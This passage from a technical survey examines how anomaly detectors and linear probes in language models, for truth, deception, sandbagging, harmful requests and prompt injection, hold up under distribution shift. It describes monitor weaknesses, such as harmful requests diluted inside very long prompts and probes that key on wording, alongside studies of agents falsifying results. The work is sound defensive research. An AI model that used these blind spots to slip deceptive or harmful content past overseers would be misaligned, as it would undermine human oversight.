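A test should begin with a list of the shifts that the model is likely to meet. The categories in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues are a useful starting point. For a driving camera, the list might look like this:

| Shift | Example | When the check should fire |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | noise or dead pixels | when the model is wrong |
| New conditions | fog, snow or darkness | when the model is wrong |
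| Known object in an unusual form | an overturned truck | when the model is wrong |
| New class | a dog, if the model has no category for dogs | always |
| Attack | painted lines that imitate a lane marking | when the attack succeeds |

To test a relation on unfamiliar inputs, the analyst holds out whole sources or classes. If the recordings come from five cameras, a random split puts images from all five into both the training and the test data, so it can't show whether the relations hold for a sixth camera. The analyst can instead learn the relations from four cameras and test them on the fifth, repeating this for each camera.

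Thousands of images from one camera still provide only one example of a change of camera. Suppose a relation is tested on five new cameras and passes on all of them. Applying the bound from the previous section to cameras instead of images gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, so the relation could still fail on nearly half of all new cameras. This bound also assumes that the five cameras are typical of future ones.

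Held-out sources need checking too. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR from one collection. They also excluded collections whose images had obvious processing artefacts, because a detector could recognise the artefacts instead of the unfamiliar objects.

Held-out sources cover only the shifts that someone has recorded, so the next step is to use a solver or an optimisation program to search for counterexamples, which are inputs that break the relation. If a solver proves that none exist, the relation is useful only as a test of the software. A realistic counterexample that the model handles correctly would cause a false alarm in use. An unrealistic one, such as random static, shows that the relation is inherited but not that it will fail in use. The search should also look for realistic inputs on which the relation holds but the model is wrong, which are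 misses.

The analyst should fix the threshold using ordinary data before measuring any results under shift. Choosing a new threshold for each shift would give results that no user could obtain, because nobody knows in advance which shift will occur. The test should run on the same type of processor as the final system, given the Mahalanobis results above.

A test report should give four counts for each shift: how often the relation held and how often it broke when the model was right, and the same two counts when the model was wrong. This separates false alarms from misses. If a check catches 95 of 100 errors in fog but only 5 of 100 at night, its average detection rate of 50% describes neither condition well. Computing the same counts for a much simpler check, which flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability, shows whether the learned relations add anything.

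Some kinds of shift should be held out until all of these choices are final. Holding out separate images of the same kind is not enough. Monitizer uses different images for tuning and testing, but when its monitor with normal distributions was tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs, its 99% detection rate on other CIFAR-10 photographs did not predict its performance on noise.

Training on unfamiliar images has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on examples of other objects as well as its own classes. For CIFAR-100, these examples came from a similar source to some of the near images. Compared with using an ordinary classifier's highest softmax probability, outlier exposure raised the AUROC by 0.08 on near shifts and 0.04 on far ones. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the AUROC rose by 0.02 on near shifts and fell by 0.01 on far ones.

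An earlier version of OpenOOD allowed the extra training images to share classes with the test images, which turned the task into ordinary classification. The new version keeps the classes used for training, tuning and testing separate. An analyst who changes a relation or threshold after seeing the final results needs unseen shifts to test it again.

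## Relations in language models and how they hold up on new inputs

The simplest relation Daikon looks for is a variable that always has the same value, x = a. Large language models have a few enormous activations that come very close to this, barely changing from one text to the next. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, and loosely defined them as activations whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer's output.

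### Activations that hardly vary

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, numbers 1415 and 2533. They appear at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. They emerge suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun and colleagues recorded two models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of three activations:

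| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median-sized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | −787.8 ± 8.0 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The largest activation in LLaMA2-13B typically varies by about 1% of its average, and the largest in LLaMA2-7B by about 5.5%. A median-sized activation varies by more than its average. Daikon's template for an exact constant would fail on the second text, but a constant with a tolerance describes the massive activations well.

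The models also depend on these constants. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%, and setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did not reduce it. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the values being large, but not noticeably on their small variations.

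The position of the massive activations depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B the number of massive activations depends on the text, with two instead of four when the text has no full stop or line break.

Later papers trace massive activations to a few early feed-forward blocks. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the output of such a block grows with the square of its input, but only for tokens whose vectors point in a particular direction. The large values persist because later layers add to the residual stream without removing them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether the block produces these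 values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge at one layer, and that the direction of the resulting vector hardly depends on the input. This was true even in Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token that could explain it.

Massive activations usually accompany attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention despite carrying little information, but this relation depends on the trained model and doesn't hold in every transformer. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing how gradients flow during training suppressed the massive activations but not the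 sinks. Sun and colleagues had already found that models trained with explicit bias terms in their attention don't develop massive activations at all.

Like the relations that hold by construction, such a constant is probably more useful for testing the software than for checking the input.

Very large activations can make an average over a text depend on the text's length. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token contributes about 25.6 to the average of coordinate 1415 in a text of 100 tokens, but only about 2.6 in a text of 1,000 tokens. If an interval for this average were learned on short texts, the averages for long texts would fall outside it, regardless of content.

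### What a linear probe learns

Most relations that researchers check in language models connect activations to a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. They usually learn these relations with a linear probe, which computes

score = w · x + b

from an activation vector x. The weights w have one entry per coordinate, and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 corresponds to 50%. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x lies along it.

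To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, some with the property and some without, and records a vector for each. An optimisation program adjusts w and b until the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A probe on a vector of 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 adjustable numbers. With 1,000 training texts, it can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the probe has found the property.

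When researchers say that a direction tracks truth, deception or harmful intent, they are stating a likely invariant, which is that the score was high on the recorded texts that had the property and low on those that didn't. This relation may come from the choice of texts, just as the range of array lengths that Daikon reported came from the choice of test inputs.

The one-class models in earlier sections learn only from ordinary inputs and react to deviations in many directions, while a probe needs examples of both classes and measures only one direction. If an unfamiliar text moves the vector at right angles to w, the probe's score doesn't change. A probe can therefore give a confident score to a text unlike any it was trained on.

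### Looking for unusual routes

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without examples of bad behaviour. The detector learns from trusted inputs what normally happens inside the model, then flags outputs that seem to come from a different internal process, even if they look acceptable.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this at the research group EleutherAI. They used "quirky" models, which are fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob, so each model has two known routes to an answer. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some separated the two cases very well on some tasks, but none worked for all models and tasks. The researchers consider the technique potentially useful when little is at stake, but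 not ready for more serious uses.

Features that capture more directly how a model reaches its output didn't help much. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes detectors based on attribution patching, which estimates how much each internal part of a model contributed to its output. None consistently beat simpler detectors that use only activations.

In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although both had the same training. Llama's smaller distance between the average activations on Alice and Bob prompts explained most of the difference.

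That distance affects how well a detector can tell the two names apart. Suppose the activations for each name follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 along the line that joins the two averages. If the averages are 3 apart, a detector that uses this line has an AUROC of 0.98. If they are 0.5 apart, the AUROC is 0.64, and a detector built from Alice prompts alone will usually do worse because it can't use the line.

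Scoring whole batches gave better results than scoring single prompts. When the Alice and Bob averages are 0.5 standard deviations apart, the mean of 100 Bob prompts differs from the Alice average by five standard errors, which is easy to detect. But a batch score can reveal only that the batch contains something unusual. It doesn't identify the prompt responsible.

### Truth on new topics and in negated sentences

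Truth probes give some of the best evidence that a learned direction can still work when the subject changes. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. These probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the English translations of Spanish words in the larger LLaMA-2 models. The two sets of statements share little vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on particular words.

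They also checked whether the probes simply measure how plausible a text is. Probes trained to recognise likely text did well on the translations, where likelihood and truth correlated at 0.95, but worse than chance on other sets, where true statements were often the less likely ones. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

Negation is harder. A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" may fail on statements such as "Paris is not in Spain". *Truth is Universal* (2024) explains this with two directions. Along the general direction, g, true statements always score higher than false ones. Along the polarity direction, p, true statements score higher if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. In simplified numbers:

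| Statement | g | p | g + p | g + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In affirmative statements g always equals p, just as the two thermometers in the previous section always gave the same reading, so the training data can't determine how much weight a probe should give each. A probe that weights them equally can't separate true negated statements from false ones. A probe that gives more weight to p ranks every false negated statement above every true one, so its AUROC is 0.

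Training on statements together with their opposites separates g from p, and *The Geometry of Truth* reports that this improved transfer. *Truth is Universal* estimates the two directions separately. Its method had the highest accuracy on unseen types of statement, but did about as well as an ordinary probe on new topics in a familiar form. This fits the explanation, since a new topic alone doesn't separate g from p.

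Probes can also fail on statements that take more computation to check. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) kept the subject the same and found that adding a few steps to the check made transfer significantly worse. At a given layer, the model may not yet have computed whether such a statement is true, in which case no probe on that layer could read the answer.

A direction can fail even when the kind of statement stays the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replayed written conversations to Gemma, a Google model, and measured a direction for factual answers along the way. The conversations involved role-play or attempts to break the model's rules. The direction kept working for general questions but reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation,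 so that factual answers scored as non-factual. Gemma hadn't written the main conversations, so the effect might differ in ordinary use.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the successes with the failures by proposing that a model has some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. The similarity between two domains' probe directions, measured in a way that accounts for correlations between activations, predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.95). This similarity is useful for explaining a failure but less useful for anticipating one, because calculating it requires a probe for the new domain, and therefore labelled examples from it.

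### Deception probes

Probes for deception have transferred worse than probes for truth. *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* describes a small independent test with three datasets and five models. One dataset, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concerns sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The author trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all three, keeping the model and layer fixed. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

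The learned direction probably pointed the wrong way in some cases. Of the 30 values, 11 were below 0.5, and those 11 must have averaged 0.41 or less for the overall mean to be 0.468. A mean this close to 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the probes carried no information about the new datasets. With only three datasets, the result may reflect these datasets more than deception in general.

Probes may transfer poorly partly because there are different types of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes that differed in training data, layer, system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the text) and method of combining tokens. The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data did. The best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception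 improved it by 0.108.

The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the test results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. On synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matched probes often but not always beat the baseline.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, such as reporting invented results. The agents ran on Gemini, and the researchers replayed the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to obtain activations. Like Gao's monitors, the probe had a high AUROC (0.979) but weak detection at a strict threshold. With a threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it detected 18.9%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so the rate for a whole task would be higher.

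A simpler method may be a better choice when it is practical to run. Anthropic compared several ways of detecting lies and found that asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model for honesty first raised this to 0.88. Truth probes did worse than both methods.

### Harmful requests

Probes that detect harmful requests have produced both the worst and some of the best transfer results. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported the worst in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last token's vector in the last layer, using harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other collections. They then tested the probes on three unseen collections: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains harmless ones.

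On held-out prompts from the training collections, accuracy was at least 98.8%. The table shows what happened elsewhere, for four of the seven models, when the harmful training prompts came from a collection called ForbiddenQuestions:

| Model | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged | Dolly prompts flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
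| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

For six of the seven models, the probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain this, because probes that still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would have flagged harmful ones more often at any threshold. When trained on the other collection, BeaverTailsEval, the probes flagged 10.5% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 12% to 21% of Dolly.

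A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while many prompts in Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are commands. A probe could separate the training collections perfectly by detecting questions, but it would then miss harmful commands and flag harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues ran several control tests that support the same conclusion. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, separated most pairs of collections with over 95% accuracy. This shows that such cues were available to the probes, though it doesn't prove that the probes used them.

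Next, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful content of prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also had the sentences rephrased, the probes flagged at most 17%. In a third test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

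The test with replaced content is the most convincing of these, because the probe's answer mostly stayed the same when the meaning changed. The rephrasing test is weaker because the probes strongly tended to classify unfamiliar text as harmless, and almost any rephrased prompt might have been classified that way. Rephrasing harmful prompts in the same way would have shown whether the probes could still detect them.

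The choice of layer and classifier made little difference. With Gemma-3-4b, probes on the first, middle and last layers flagged 24%, 38% and 34% of AdvBench. When asked directly whether each prompt was harmful, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. So the models could recognise harm in these prompts, but the probes didn't detect it from the recorded vectors.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found nearly the opposite in 2025. They also took their harmless training prompts from Alpaca, but they took their harmful ones from HarmBench and prepared the data much more carefully. They removed formatting differences between the two collections, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful,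 such as ones asking how many words a harmful request contained.

A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect on the 3,850 prompts of the shifted test. This test used other prompt collections, two jailbreaks that the probe hadn't seen, and new kinds of harmless disguise, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

AdvBench was part of the unfamiliar test data in both studies, so unfamiliar prompts alone can't explain the difference. The most obvious cause is the training data. Smith and colleagues trained their probe on harmless prompts that looked harmful and harmful prompts that looked innocent, which made wording an unreliable guide. But the studies also used different models, layers and token positions, although Wang and colleagues' results varied little with the layer.

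### Longer prompts in Gemini

Some probes fail for reasons unrelated to what they learned about individual tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mainly on prompts under 10,000 tokens and tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of code.

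Their basic probe averages the scores of all n tokens:

score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ) + b

Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 4, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and b = 0. The request alone averages 4, so the probe flags it. When the same request appears among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.999, so the probe misses it even though the request's tokens still score 4.

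Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution but gives ordinary text many more chances to cause a false alarm.

The solution that Kramár and colleagues selected lies between these. For every window of ten consecutive tokens, the probe calculates a weighted average with weights that it has learned from the activations, and it then takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with some alternatives:

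| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for all tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
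| Selected probe (highest window of ten) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts fixed the problem but was 22 times as expensive. The selected probe nearly matched this result without training on any long prompts. Its threshold was also set using short prompts, so the test reflects what a developer could have achieved before seeing the new data.

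The linear probe with the highest moving average appears good at finding attacks, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. The percentages in that test are consistent with a sample of only 61 conversations, so each conversation would change the rate by 1.6 points.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks in these conversations, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Fixing one kind of shift doesn't fix the others, and no monitor in the study was best on all of them. Google still used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, where their low compute use matters as much as their accuracy.

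### Whether sparse-autoencoder features transfer better

Sparse autoencoders, which express an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, seemed likely to help probes transfer to new inputs. A probe on raw activations can combine thousands of small cues, including accidental ones. If a single feature represented harmful intent, a probe that used only that feature would have fewer accidental cues to learn from.

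Smith and colleagues tested this with their harmful prompts. A probe on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but clearly worse than the ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Giving a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction of each vector instead of the original also reduced transfer. The probe could use every coordinate in both cases, so the reconstruction must have lost information about harmful intent. The autoencoder's features still helped find the formatting differences between the collections. Removing those differences probably helped the linear probe too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

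*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered a much larger set of 113 classification tasks. Eight of these also had shifted versions: three in another language, three with altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two with unusually hard examples of grammar and logic. Probes on raw activations generally transferred better than probes on sparse autoencoder features.

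One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for the language of the examples. Removing features that seemed irrelevant to the task raised the AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 in one case and 0.052 in another, far too little to make up the loss.

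The same study shows that a weak baseline can make feature probes look better than they are. Feature probes beat raw-activation probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token. Letting the feature probes use each feature's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes also had a good way to use the whole text.

Features may also fail to match anything the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested new combinations of familiar concepts, for example training on A with B and B with C, then testing on A with C. When there were more concepts than coordinates, sparse autoencoders failed to recover them. A slower method that searches for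 each input's best combination of features succeeded on this artificial data.

Results for image models are mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features transferred better than raw activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that a linear classifier on raw activations recognised familiar objects with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998, while the best combinations of features scored 0.897 and 0.752 for two types of autoencoder. However, labelled examples gave the linear classifier an advantage, and the test didn't involve a shift. For language models, the evidence so far favours probes on raw activations.

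### Telling the explanations apart

There are three common explanations for a probe's failure on new inputs. The probe may have learned wording or format instead of the property, its training set may have been too narrow, or the model may represent the property differently in the new setting. The first two often go together, because a narrow training set lets a probe succeed by recognising format.

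Two additional probes can help to separate a narrow training set from a changed representation. One learns from labelled examples of the new setting only, and the other learns from both settings together. The researcher tests each on held-out examples from both settings:

| Probe trained on the new setting | Probe trained on both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works in the new setting | works in both | the original training set was too narrow |
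| works in the new setting | fails in one or both | the model uses different directions in the two settings |
| fails in the new setting | fails in the new setting | a linear probe can't read the property at this layer and position |

A joint probe can also succeed by learning a separate shortcut for each setting. A test on a third setting guards against this.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran a test of this kind with eight changes of writing style. Deception probes with standard training were fragile, and more so in the larger model. When the training data included several styles, the mean AUROC on styles the probe had never seen was 0.979 to 0.983 for models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. Both models therefore had a single direction that worked across styles, and the failure came from the narrow training data rather than from a more complicated representation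 of deception in the larger model. The test covered only changes of style, so it doesn't show that one direction covers every kind of deception.

Neither the length nor the style of the text can explain the reversal over a conversation, because the factual direction still worked for general questions at the same point in the same conversation. The model seems to have represented the answers about the conversation's subject differently. Adding more topics or styles to the training data might not help here. The data would need to include conversations like these, and if the same direction has opposite meanings in the two settings, the probe would have to find another direction that doesn't reverse.

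Editing the text is the best way to find out what a probe learned instead of the intended property. Wang and colleagues edited texts to change their meaning while keeping their form. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a simpler case, in which the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. The best features responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts in the collection more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. Removing the last character from every text would remove this cue.

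The Gemini results point to a cause of failure that the usual explanations leave out, which is the averaging of token scores across a prompt. Comparing the scores for individual tokens with the score for the whole prompt can show whether the probe or the averaging failed. If the tokens of a harmful request still score highly in a long prompt, a better way of combining the scores may be enough, without new training data.

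More training data of the same general kind can also help probes hold up on new inputs. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) studied probes that detect when a language model has read instructions planted by an attacker. With few training examples, the probes' AUROC rose quickly on the training data but lagged on strictly separate test data. The gap narrowed as the training set grew. Probes trained in one language also transferred well to another, unlike the feature for "living room".

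When a probe remains unreliable near its threshold, a developer can pass the uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. They used the probe's classification if its score was below the lower threshold or above the higher one, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the rest. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Gemini for everything. These error rates were highly uncertain, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The method also can't correct the probe's confident errors. The basic linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, and if it scored them below the lower threshold, Gemini would not receive them.
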